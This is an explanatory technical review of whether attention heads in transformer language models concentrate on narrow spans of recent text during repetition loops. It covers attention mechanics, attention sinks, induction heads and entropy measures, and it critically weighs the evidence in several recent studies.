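# Do attention heads collapse onto narrow spans of text when language models repeat themselves?

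## How attention heads read earlier text, and what "collapse" means

A language model sometimes falls into a repetition loop, in which it keeps generating the same sequence of tokens. One proposed explanation involves attention heads, the units inside a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. On this account, some heads fix on a short stretch of recent output at every step, and the model keeps reproducing that stretch. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) state this most directly in *LoopGuard*, claiming that collapsed attention patterns drive the loops. Heads might concentrate on recent text during a loop without helping to cause it, so the concentration and its causal role need separate evidence.

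### From probabilities to text

A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the tokens so far to assign every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one token, the software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Pure sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. Top-p sampling does the same but only among the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

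Whether a model can leave a repetition loop depends partly on the decoding rule. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, worked out when each rule allows escape. Pure sampling always leaves some chance of it. If the model completes another copy of the repeated passage with a constant probability of 0.9, the loop runs for nine more copies on average; at 0.99, it runs for ninety-nine. Under top-p with a threshold of 0.9, escape is impossible at any step where the loop's next token has a probability of at least 0.9, because every other token is discarded. Under greedy decoding, the loop continues whenever its next token is the most probable, even if the probabilities are 0.40 for that token and 0.35 for the runner-up. (The "lock" in the title is a property of the decoding rule, not of an attention head.) A loop under greedy decoding could therefore persist while every head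 works normally.

### One head, four tokens

For each token, a head computes three lists of numbers from the token's current representation: a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies the current token's query with the key of every token so far, its own included, and turns the results into weights. In the standard form, which Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, also use,

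$$a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}\,v_i .$$

Here $q_t$ is the query at position $t$, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum is called the softmax. The attention weight $a_{t,i}$ is the share of the head's attention that token $i$ receives, and $o_t$ is the head's output.

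Take the text "the cat saw the", with the head at the last token and $d=4$. Suppose the query's dot products with the four keys are 2, 6, 0 and 4. Dividing by $\sqrt4=2$ gives scores of 1, 3, 0 and 2. Their exponentials are 2.72, 20.09, 1 and 7.39, which sum to 31.19, so the attention weights are 0.087, 0.644, 0.032 and 0.237. The head reads mostly from "cat". If the four value vectors have 2, 10, 0 and 0 in one coordinate, the head's output in that coordinate is 0.087 × 2 + 0.644 × 10, or about 6.6.

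Doubling all four scores raises the weight on "cat" from 0.644 to 0.865. A head can therefore become sharper because its queries and keys grow longer, with no change in what it matches. The weights also sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, so four equal scores give each token 0.25. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, describe a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks based on this constraint, in which a head with nothing useful to read puts its weight on a token of little meaning.

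### Layers, cache and position

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with many attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network. The heads and the feed-forward network add their outputs to each token's representation, a running sum called the residual stream. Skip connections carry the old sum forward unchanged. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the final sum at the last position.

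Each head's output is therefore one of many terms in a sum, and a large attention weight does not guarantee a large contribution. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than the average for other tokens, so a head that puts 97% of its weight there may add almost nothing to the sum. Heads can also work in combination, because a head in a later layer can read the output of a head in an earlier one.

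Once the model has processed a token, that token's keys and values stay the same. Inference software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them at each step instead of recomputing them. Some systems delete entries to save memory, and the softmax then runs over the remaining entries. Deleting "cat" in the example changes the other three weights from 0.087, 0.032 and 0.237 to 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665. The head now reads mostly from the current token, even though the head itself has not changed.

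The attention formula so far doesn't account for token order. Many current models add this information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position affects the dot product of a rotated query and key only through the difference between their angles, so a head's score depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. For example, if the query and key are the same before rotation, positions 110 and 100 produce the same score as positions 1,110 and 1,100.

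### Four patterns that look alike

Researchers usually plot a head's attention weights as a grid, with a row for each current token, a column for each earlier token, and darker cells for higher weights. Several different attention patterns produce rows with only a few dark cells.

| Pattern | Where the weight falls | Trace on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | Usually the first token | Vertical line at the left edge |
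| Previous-token head | One token back | Unbroken diagonal |
| Induction head | The token after an earlier occurrence of the current one | Partial diagonals, where text repeats |
| Head locking | The same short span of recent output | Vertical stripes over that span |

Su and colleagues define an attention sink as a token that receives a large attention weight although its meaning is irrelevant to the prediction. Under this definition, a heavily weighted token whose meaning matters to the prediction is not a sink.

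Previous-token heads attend by position rather than content. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) examines heads of this diagonal type in models with RoPE and attributes the variation in their scores almost entirely to RoPE's rotation. In each of three models of 124 to 410 million parameters, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found exactly one head that was extremely selective for the previous token.

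*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of two heads in different layers. The first head copies information about the previous token into each token. The second, called an induction head, can then find an earlier occurrence of the current token, attend to the token that followed it, and raise that token's probability. The head in the worked example is an induction head because, at the second "the", it attends to "cat", the word that followed the first "the". Formally, an induction head attends to the token that would come next if the earlier pattern repeated, and its output promotes that token.

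Researchers score a head by feeding the model a sequence twice and averaging the attention weight that each token in the second copy places on the token after its first occurrence. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) used 1,000 common tokens. On a similar test with random sequences, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B (roughly 30 of 1,024) score 0.3 or more, and that some reach 0.98.

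The claim about loops depends on head locking, in which a head places most of its attention weight on the same short span of recent output, step after step. Induction can look very similar. If a model is repeating a five-token phrase, the current token last occurred five positions back, so an induction head attends to the token four positions back. It does this at every step, with its attention either within the latest copy of the phrase or spread over several copies. A researcher who records only that the weight falls on recent, repeated text could mistake this for locking, although the head is doing exactly what it does in text without loops and the repetition came first. In the grid, a head fixed on one span leaves a vertical stripe, while an induction head's target moves forward with the text.

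Stripes can also come from heads that favor particular tokens wherever they occur. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) sorted 149 heads in a protein model that respond to two-copy repeats. They found 99 that attend at fixed distances, a small group of induction heads, and 43 that favor particular amino acids wherever these occur. The last group produces vertical lines. A head in a text model that favors newlines or quotation marks would likewise produce stripes in a loop full of them, without specially favoring recent text.

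Most heads combine several operations. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) divided the attention weight of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, excluding attention sinks, among twelve operations. In the median head, the largest operation accounted for less than a quarter of the weight. Pooled across heads, the previous token received 8.1% of the weight and the seven tokens before it another 18.1%, so a fair amount of attention to recent text is normal.

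### Measuring concentration

The usual measure of spread is the entropy of the attention weights, $H=-\sum_i a_{t,i}\ln a_{t,i}$. It is zero when one token has all the weight and highest when all tokens have equal weight. Over four tokens, the even distribution (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, while (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97) has an entropy of 0.17. The head in the worked example has an entropy of 0.95. Since the maximum grows with the length of the text, many comparisons divide the entropy by it, which turns these three values into 1, 0.12 and 0.68.

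Entropy does not depend on which token gets the weight. Moving the 0.97 from the last token to the first leaves it at 0.17, so a sink and a locked head can have the same entropy. A second measure, the total weight on the last $w$ tokens, $\sum_{i=t-w+1}^{t}a_{t,i}$, can tell them apart. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) used a window of five tokens, alongside separate scores for the previous token, the first token and induction. But window weight is close to 1 for any previous-token head, whether or not the text loops. A head would count as locked if its window weight rose above its level on text that does not loop and stayed there for many steps. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), a study of loops in reasoning models, includes a comparison of this kind between looping and non-looping runs.

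To measure sinks, Gu and colleagues average the weight that a head gives the first token over all positions in the text. The sink rate is the share of heads whose average exceeds a threshold, which they set at 0.3 for texts of 64 tokens. A head that spread its weight evenly would score about 0.07 at that length, so 0.3 is a high threshold, though they acknowledge that the choice has no principled basis. The sink rate also tends to fall as texts get longer, so comparisons need a fixed length. Su and colleagues instead count a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each position's weights sum to 1, so the average total is always 1, and with a factor of 1,000 no token can qualify in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Percentages from the two methods are not comparable.

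### Other things named "collapse"

Much of the literature treats attention collapse as a training problem. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked entropy during training and found that very low values accompanied oscillating or diverging loss. They also cut the temperature of the attention scores in a vision transformer to a tenth, which multiplies the scores by ten. Early in training, this pushed entropy close to zero and made training unstable, but when they made the change at epoch 50, the model could recover. Low entropy is not harmful in itself. *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) distinguishes a "benign" collapse, in which each token attends to few others but the rows of the attention grid remain varied, from a "malignant" one, in which the rows also become alike and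 training crashes.

In rank collapse, which is nearly the reverse of head locking, the representations of different tokens converge until the model can no longer tell them apart. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) showed this happening rapidly in three well-known architectures without their skip connections. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, produced it in small language models by weakening the same connections. The collapsed heads spread their weight almost evenly, with normalized attention entropy of 0.94 to 0.99, against 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that transformers use attention sinks to counter this kind of mixing, which would make this form of concentrated attention a protection against rank collapse.

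Other papers use "collapse" to describe a model's output. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (Fan, Ma and Li, 2026) uses "attention collapse" for repetitive token loops, but the improvement it reports is measured in the text, as a fall in repeated two-token sequences from 0.073 to near zero. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) flags a "within-output collapse" when at least half of an output's four-token sequences are repeats. *PARSA-Bench* (2026), a test of Persian speech models, records a "repetition collapse" when a transcript is at least three times too long and one token fills 30% of it. Neither of these two definitions involves attention heads. Counting these papers as evidence that heads concentrate during loops would assume the answer to the question this report is asking. "Model collapse", the decline of models trained on their own output, is a different subject.

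### What a general feature would require

Calling head collapse a general feature of looping transformers implies, first, that it occurs across model families, sizes and prompts, including prompts not designed to cause loops. There is good reason not to assume this from one or two models. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, ran 17 models from 96 random two-token starts, each time taking the most probable next token given only the last two, and counted how often a run ended on a single token repeating itself. Pythia-160M did so in 43% of runs and GPT-Neo-125M in 5%, though the two are similar in size and were trained on the same collection of text. Nine tokens of preceding text can also move the rate across most of its range. The census measured a much simpler behavior than a loop in ordinary generation and did not examine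 heads, but if even this behavior varies so much between similar models, a pattern found in one family is weak evidence about another.

The second requirement is that the concentration helps cause the repetition. The most direct test is ablation, which means switching off a component to see how the output changes. Ablation needs a control, because damaging any part of a model may disturb a loop. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* compared removing induction heads with removing randomly chosen heads from outside the 300 highest-scoring. Activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run into another, can test whether activity from a looping run starts a loop in a run that isn't looping. Timing also matters, because concentration that appears only after several repetitions cannot have started them, though it could still help keep them going.

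Evidence this strong tends to be scarcer for larger models. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, with more than 50,000 ablations of individual heads. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but medium and correlational for large models.

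## Attention recorded while a model is looping

Xu and colleagues say that in long-context generation, where a model reads thousands of tokens before it starts to write, some heads repeatedly lock onto a narrow suffix (the last stretch of the generated text). They describe the resulting attention as stable and highly concentrated. To produce loops on demand, they built a benchmark called LoopBench. *Circular Reasoning* has an unrelated benchmark of the same name, so the first is called cache LoopBench here and the second reasoning LoopBench.

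Cache LoopBench has 500 prompts. In 300 of them, the model must pick out the people, places and organizations in messy news transcripts and list them as JSON, a data format full of braces and quotation marks. In the other 200, the model must interpret a story, correct its interpretation, expand it and start over. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. In one example, the model lists government departments and then writes the entry for the U.S. Air Force Academy over and over.

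Xu and colleagues' direct evidence about attention is one appendix figure, which shows attention maps from "selected heads" in layers 16 and 20 to 22 during loops. Each panel has narrow vertical stripes, which they compare to a barcode and interpret as heads locked onto a small repeated suffix. The caption does not name the model, but it can't be Llama3.2-1B, which has only 16 layers.

The figure leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge the claim. Xu and colleagues don't report how many heads show stripes or how they selected the ones they printed. If they picked heads because the stripes were clear, the figure shows that such heads exist but not whether they are common. They also don't show the same heads in a run that did not loop. They describe the figure as qualitative support, which is fair. But they also write that locking is more pronounced in smaller models, and they base this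 on a plot of how many runs have not yet collapsed at each step, which measures the output rather than attention.

A concentration score would have been easy to add, such as the local enrichment score in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026). ("Looped" here describes models that run the same layers several times, not models that repeat text.) Local enrichment is the attention weight on the current token and the four before it, divided by the weight those five tokens would get if attention were spread evenly. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a head that puts 30% of its weight on those five tokens scores 60, because an even spread would give them 0.5%.

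The missing control matters more than the missing score, because some heads also concentrate their attention in text that isn't looping. In the protein model studied in *Induction Meets Biology*, induction heads and heads that attend at fixed distances typically had lower attention entropy than other heads. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined induction heads in Llama-2-7B on sentences that repeat a country name only once. These heads attended strongly to the earlier mention when the wording around it matched, but not in the control sentences.

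### What the stripes could be

Induction heads leave diagonals, so the vertical stripes are evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that Xu and colleagues mistook ordinary induction heads for locked ones. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how the maps are drawn. In a panel with 50 rows of queries and 2,500 columns of earlier tokens, a diagonal moves sideways by only 2% of the panel's width, so it looks vertical.

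If the stripes are vertical, heads that favor particular tokens could also explain them. The looping entry for the Air Force Academy contains 12 quotation marks, several commas and a pair of braces. A head that puts its spare attention on opening braces would produce one stripe per entry, evenly spaced. It might produce the same stripes over a JSON list in which no entry repeats. Long runs of repeated tokens may also attract attention much as the first token does, an effect that *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes in LLaMA-2.

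The stripes are also hard to read as heads locking onto recent output. If a head stays on one copy of a 30-token entry while the model writes ten more, that copy is 300 tokens back and no longer part of a narrow suffix. If the head instead keeps up with the newest copy, its target has to jump forward once per cycle, and the map should show a staircase of short stripes. Long unbroken stripes therefore don't fit a head that follows the latest text. They fit better with a head that attends to a certain kind of token wherever it occurs. Xu and colleagues' own argument from RoPE also supports this, since it implies that a score recurs when the query and the key both move ahead by one cycle. That allows diagonals, or a stripe on the same token in every copy, but not a head that stays on a single copy.

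Printing the tokens under the columns would resolve much of this uncertainty. If the stripes fall on braces and quotation marks, the heads are probably delimiter heads, whereas stripes on "Air Force Academy" would make the case for locking much stronger.

### The V-shaped pattern in reasoning models

*Circular Reasoning* studied loops in two models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. It used Reasoning LoopBench, a set of 700 prompts. Some require precise arithmetic, such as computing hundreds of digits of a square root, and others are logic tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying. The paper distinguishes numerical loops, in which digits repeat for more than 500 tokens in total, from statement loops, in which whole sentences recur.

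The paper reports "V-shaped" attention in both kinds of loop and both models. Attention weight is high on the attention sinks at the start of the text, low through the middle, and high again on the most recent tokens, which the paper defines as the last 128. The paper uses this pattern to explain why loops persist. Once repeated text fills the recent window, the model attends mostly to its own repetitions. This makes the same tokens more probable, and the next copy fills the window again.

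However, the V shape is not specific to loops. The paper notes that the pattern agrees with earlier findings about attention over long texts and that it works well in normal generation. It includes no V-shape maps from runs that didn't loop, so we can't tell whether the V is steeper in a loop. The 128-token window is also wide enough to hold four copies of a 30-token sentence, and a head could spread its weight across all of them without concentrating on any. The V shape may well help explain why a model keeps repeating itself once it has started, but it is weak evidence that heads collapse onto narrow spans.

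The paper also reports that the repeated tokens attract more and more attention as the loop continues, and calls the rise abnormal. Some rise is unavoidable if the plotted value is the total attention to repeated tokens. If a model has written 4,000 tokens when it starts repeating a 40-token sentence, repeated text makes up 9% of the text after ten copies and a third after fifty. A head that spread its attention evenly over all tokens would therefore put more weight on repeated text without changing its behavior. Dividing by the share of repeated tokens, as local enrichment does for the last five tokens, would remove this effect, but the paper describes no such correction.

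The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen2.5 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so both models come from the Qwen family. *Circular Reasoning* lists its reliance on DeepSeek and Qwen models among its limitations, but its appendix cites the agreement between the two as evidence that the pattern is universal.

### "But" and "Wait"

For statement loops, the paper does compare looping runs with non-looping ones. It starts from a list of words, including "But", "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively", that often open a sentence when a reasoning model's output expresses doubt or changes direction. The paper calls them high-entropy tokens because they occur where the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens.

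The comparison used 50 looping and 50 non-looping samples, and measured how often these words occurred and what share of the attention they received at each stage of a run. Both figures were higher in a fixed window just before the verbatim repetition began than earlier in the same runs, in a window after the repetition had set in, or in the non-looping samples. Plots for five of the words show the same spike in Qwen3-8B. *Circular Reasoning* concludes that the imbalance in attention is a key driver of statement loops.

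This is the best controlled attention measurement in either paper, but it supports head locking less directly than it may seem to. The plots show how much attention a word such as "Wait" places on earlier occurrences of itself, excluding attention sinks and the last 128 tokens. Xu and colleagues say that locked heads attend to the recent tokens these plots exclude. The plots therefore record long-range attention to earlier moments of hesitation, which is different from fixation on a narrow suffix.

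The two peaks are also hard to separate. If "Wait" goes from one token in a hundred to three in a hundred, its share of the attention triples even if each occurrence receives the same weight as before. Measuring the attention per occurrence would show whether the heads or the text had changed. The share falls again once the repetition is stable, so attention to these words probably doesn't keep a loop running, though it could help start one.

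### Certain outputs and matching states

The clearest change at the start of a loop is in the model's predictions. Output entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and is separate from a head's attention entropy. *Circular Reasoning* found that output entropy drops abruptly toward zero when the repetition begins, but keeps fluctuating in runs that don't loop. This held for both models and both kinds of loop.

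Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) found the same thing earlier in a much smaller model. In *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting*, they generated 5,000 continuations of "She walks in beauty" with GPT-2 Small, using top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95. In the runs that looped, a repeated word's probability approached 1 after a few appearances and the output entropy approached 0. They explained this from the model's predictions alone, without examining attention.

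*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) wrote a loop into the input instead of waiting for the model to produce one, placing copies of the sentence "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place" after a fixed opening. The probabilities of the repeated tokens still rose quickly and leveled off near certainty. Because the copies were part of the input, an earlier collapse of attention could not have produced them. Repeated text in the context is therefore enough to make a model nearly certain of the next copy, and the drop in output entropy is weak evidence of what the heads were doing before the loop.

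*Circular Reasoning* also compared the model's internal activity at a recurring token, such as a "But" at the start of a paragraph, with its activity at the same token one cycle earlier. It did this for every layer, and separately for the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward networks. As the loop went on, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) rose to nearly 1 and the distance between the vectors shrank to nearly zero.

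Much of this is expected. By the tenth cycle, the current "But" follows nearly the same long stretch of text as the previous one, and under RoPE the distances to that text are also the same. Near-identical inputs should give near-identical states, whether the loop came from locked heads or from induction heads copying normally.

The paper assigned each sentence to one of 200 clusters according to the model's final-layer state and found that runs began cycling through the same clusters while the wording was still changing. A linear classifier distinguished looping states from normal ones with more than 99% accuracy, so the paper used it as an alarm. Across eight models, the alarm went off before the verbatim repetition in 64% to 76% of looping runs, on average 36 to 51 sentences ahead. It also went off in 24% to 34% of the runs that never looped.

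So the first repeated sentence may come late in the process, at least in reasoning models, which complicates any argument from timing. If heads narrowed their attention 100 tokens before the first verbatim repeat, the narrowing would seem to come before the loop, but the model might already have been repeating the same few ideas for more than 1,000 tokens.

### Individual heads from cycle to cycle

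Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tracked individual heads through successive cycles in three Pythia models with 70 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. To get natural loops, they gave the model the first 50 characters of human-written sentences and kept the cases in which greedy decoding fell into a cycle. For comparison, they built prompts that already contained two copies of the repeated passage. The model produced the same output in both settings, but in the second it did so because the prompt set a pattern to copy.

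They measured each head's contribution, not its attention weights. They trained a mapping from a head's output to the vocabulary and used it to calculate how much the head favored the token that would continue the cycle over the most likely token that would break it. A positive value means the head pushes toward another repetition.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, when the prompt contained the pattern, most heads' effect on repetition stayed close to zero, while a few heads promoted it and a growing number suppressed it. In natural loops, most heads promoted repetition to some degree and none strongly suppressed it. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that natural loops come from an effect distributed across many heads.

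In natural loops, one head in layer 8 stands out, but most of the other heads also contribute. This fits poorly with the idea that a small subset of heads narrows its attention and sustains the loop. If such heads were mainly responsible, one would expect a few large contributions among many small ones. A small subset better describes the prompted copying. The measurement can't rule out locking, since a head may contribute a lot while attending broadly or very little while attending to one token.

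Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, are active both in natural loops and when the prompt is repetitive. In natural loops, their activity rises only slightly at first, then jumps to its maximum at the second cycle. After that peak, both heads contribute less, although the loop continues. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first repetitions set off the same copying behavior that a repetitive prompt would.

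The result does not clearly hold at other model sizes. The 70-million-parameter model relied on the same two heads in both settings. The largest model showed hints of the middle model's contrast, but Mahaut and Franzon ran it at reduced numerical precision and advise caution.

### Averages over many heads

The earliest study of attention during repetition, *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation* (Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2021), measured how much attention changes from one sentence to the next, not how narrow it is. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on short stories, gave it five sentences and let it write five more with greedy decoding. In 35.4% of cases, a generated sentence exactly repeated the one before it.

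Dong and colleagues averaged the attention from each generated sentence to each prompt sentence over all 720 heads, then measured how much this average changed from one generated sentence to the next. The change was far smaller when the second sentence repeated the first. (The caption and the text assign opposite colors to the two curves, so this paragraph follows the text on which change was smaller.) They call this an association and suggest that the model's attention may not shift enough between sentences.

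Again, the repeated text explains part of the finding. Two identical sentences produce similar queries, so the model attends to the prompt in similar ways. The result also covers only attention to the prompt, not to recent output. Attention that stays the same from one sentence to the next could be broad or narrow.

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan and write whole books and examined its attention during generation. In one run that fell into repetition, attention to earlier parts of the text oscillated in step with the loop, while successful runs had stable patterns. This observation and Dong and colleagues' finding can both be true, because Dong and colleagues averaged over whole sentences. When each cycle is one sentence, averaging removes an oscillation that repeats every cycle. A single failed run is weak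 evidence, but it shows that attention can move during a loop.

Averaging over heads can similarly hide changes in a few of them. *VideoSTF* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition in models that describe videos and, unusually, compared repetitive descriptions with normal ones. The share of attention on the video fell from 19.3% to 9.6% in repetitive descriptions and from 19.0% to 9.5% in normal ones, so attention to the video seems to fall no further when models repeat themselves. But these figures average over all heads and layers. If 20 of 1,024 heads each moved 60% of their weight from the video to the latest phrase, the average would change by only 1.2 percentage points, and changes in other heads could easily offset that.

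*Counting on Thinking* (2026) calculates normalized attention entropy separately for each head before any averaging, because heads specialize and an average over all of them mixes attention that serves different functions. The paper studies how models gather evidence, not how they loop, but the same procedure would suit a study of loops.

Repetition can also accompany attention that looks less focused. *Context Tokens are Anchors* (2026) examined LLaDA-V, a model that fills in many masked tokens in parallel instead of writing from left to right. When the researchers added a cache to speed it up, the model began to repeat words, mostly "the", "of" and "a", and its attention maps became more random. This shows that transformers can produce repetition without narrow attention, but LLaDA-V generates text too differently to be a counterexample to claims about ordinary language models.

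### What timing can establish

A better observational study would record each head's attention entropy and its weight on recent tokens from well before a loop until well into it. No study published by December 2026 seems to have done this with a matched control. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) uses part of this design. To find components whose activity differs in a loop, it compares text that ends 50 tokens before the loop starts with text that begins 50 tokens after the loop starts. Omitting the 100 tokens in between gives a clean contrast between the two states, but it means the comparison can't show what changed first.

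The control would need to include harmless repetition as well as ordinary prose. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) looked for internal features (patterns of activity that tend to stand for one thing) whose values rise during endless repetition. It found some that stay near zero in normal responses, then jump and remain high. Harmless repetition involved the same features, although the researchers had expected different ones. Attention heads could easily behave the same way. If a head narrows both in a runaway loop and while copying a song's chorus, its narrowing would be a response to repetition rather than a sign of failure.

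If such a study found heads that narrow before every loop and never in control text, those heads would make a good warning signal, but their narrowing could still be a by-product of whatever caused the loop. *Circular Reasoning* traces statement loops to an impasse, in which the model can't solve the problem but keeps trying. Being stuck might lead the model to write "Wait" more often, attend more to its earlier attempts and begin to repeat itself. The attention would then change before the loop began, but correcting the attention would not prevent the loop.

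## How common concentrated heads are in ordinary text

The lack of control maps from normal text matters because, in many models, most heads are highly concentrated even when the model isn't repeating itself. The weight usually falls on the first token, although in some heads it falls on the last few.

### The discovery of attention sinks

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to let a chatbot run indefinitely. The KV cache grows with every token, so they tried window attention, which keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This worked until the window filled up and the software deleted the first token's keys and values, when the model's predictions became much worse.

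They measured the damage with perplexity, $\exp(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of the text's $N$ tokens. A model that always spread its probability evenly over five tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of 5. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, and 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks raised the perplexity only to 5.60, so their content hardly matters.

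Other models depend on the first tokens to very different degrees. The caches below held 2,048 tokens, or 4,096 for Llama-2-7B.

| Model | Perplexity, recent tokens only | With the first token kept | With the first four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 9.59 |

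Losing the first tokens raises Falcon-7B's perplexity by about half and Llama-2-7B's by a factor of 350.

Xiao and colleagues plotted attention in Llama-2-7B and found that heads in the first two layers attended more to recent tokens, while heads in all later layers attended heavily to the first token. If the first token held 90% of a head's attention weight, deleting it would make every other weight ten times as large. A head that had added almost nothing to the residual stream would then add ten times as much information from the other tokens.

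They called these tokens attention sinks and suggested that the first token becomes one because every later token can attend to it. BERT, an older model in which tokens can also attend to later ones, fits this explanation. Su and colleagues report that its heads favor the text's opening marker in early layers, the marker between sentences in middle layers, and punctuation such as periods in deep layers.

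Perplexity on a book measures how well a model predicts existing text, not how it writes. The experiment therefore shows that these models need the tokens their heads concentrate on, but not that losing a sink makes a model repeat itself.

### Sink rates from model to model

For a model with $L$ layers, $H$ heads per layer and a text of $T$ tokens, the sink rate is

$$\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a^{(l,h)}_{t,1}>\varepsilon\right].$$

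Here $\varepsilon$ is the threshold, and the bracket counts as 1 if a head's average exceeds it and as 0 otherwise. With 64 tokens and a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues found these rates:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% |

The high rates on random tokens suggest that sinks don't depend on sensible text, though text made of one repeated token is a striking exception, which a later section covers. Rates were almost the same across 17 categories of text. Training models to follow instructions also changed the rates little in the LLaMA models, but it lowered Mistral-7B's to 88.3%. Sinks appeared even in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters.

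*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* gives lower figures for the newer Llama 3.1 models. Sink heads made up 46.0% of the 1,024 heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73.5% of 5,120 in the 70-billion model and 78.3% of 16,128 in the 405-billion model. The 8B figure can't be compared directly with the one for LLaMA3-8B, which is twice as high, because the paper used a threshold of 0.8 and different prompts. The rise with size is more trustworthy, since the paper tested all three models on the same 170 prompts with the same threshold.

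Whether a head counts as a sink head can depend on the text length and the threshold, even when the head's behavior stays the same. Suppose a head's exponentiated score for the first token is always 100 times its exponentiated score for any other token. The first token then receives $100/(99+t)$ of the weight at position $t$. This averages about 0.78 over a text of 64 tokens and about 0.24 over one of 1,000 tokens. At a threshold of 0.3, the head counts as a sink head only in the shorter text, and at 0.8 it counts as one in neither.

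The sink rate also depends on whether the prompt begins with the special marker that many models use to open a text. In a 120-million-parameter model trained with this marker always in first position, the sink rate was 90.8% with the marker and 0.05% without it. The model also predicted text far worse without the marker, so a low sink rate can simply result from leaving out a token the model relies on.

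Some models also seem to have fewer first-token sinks than the figures for LLaMA suggest. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, adjusted the threshold until 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct counted as sink heads. The resulting threshold was 0.077 on one set of questions, 0.109 on another and 0.265 on a third, so at 0.3 no more than 15% of the heads would count on any set. Prompt length may be part of the reason, because the two sets with the lowest thresholds put five worked examples before each question.

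Su and colleagues cite a different kind of figure for LLaMA and other widely used models, reporting that in 98% of heads the first token frequently receives more attention than any other token. These heads aren't necessarily concentrated, because in a long text a token could receive the most attention with a weight of only 0.05.

### How a sink forms

The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its weight on itself is always 1 and each head outputs that token's value vector unchanged. At later tokens, a head outputs a weighted average of several value vectors, which reduces their differences. If a head at the hundredth token gave equal weight to 100 unrelated value vectors, its output would vary only about a tenth as much as a single vector does.

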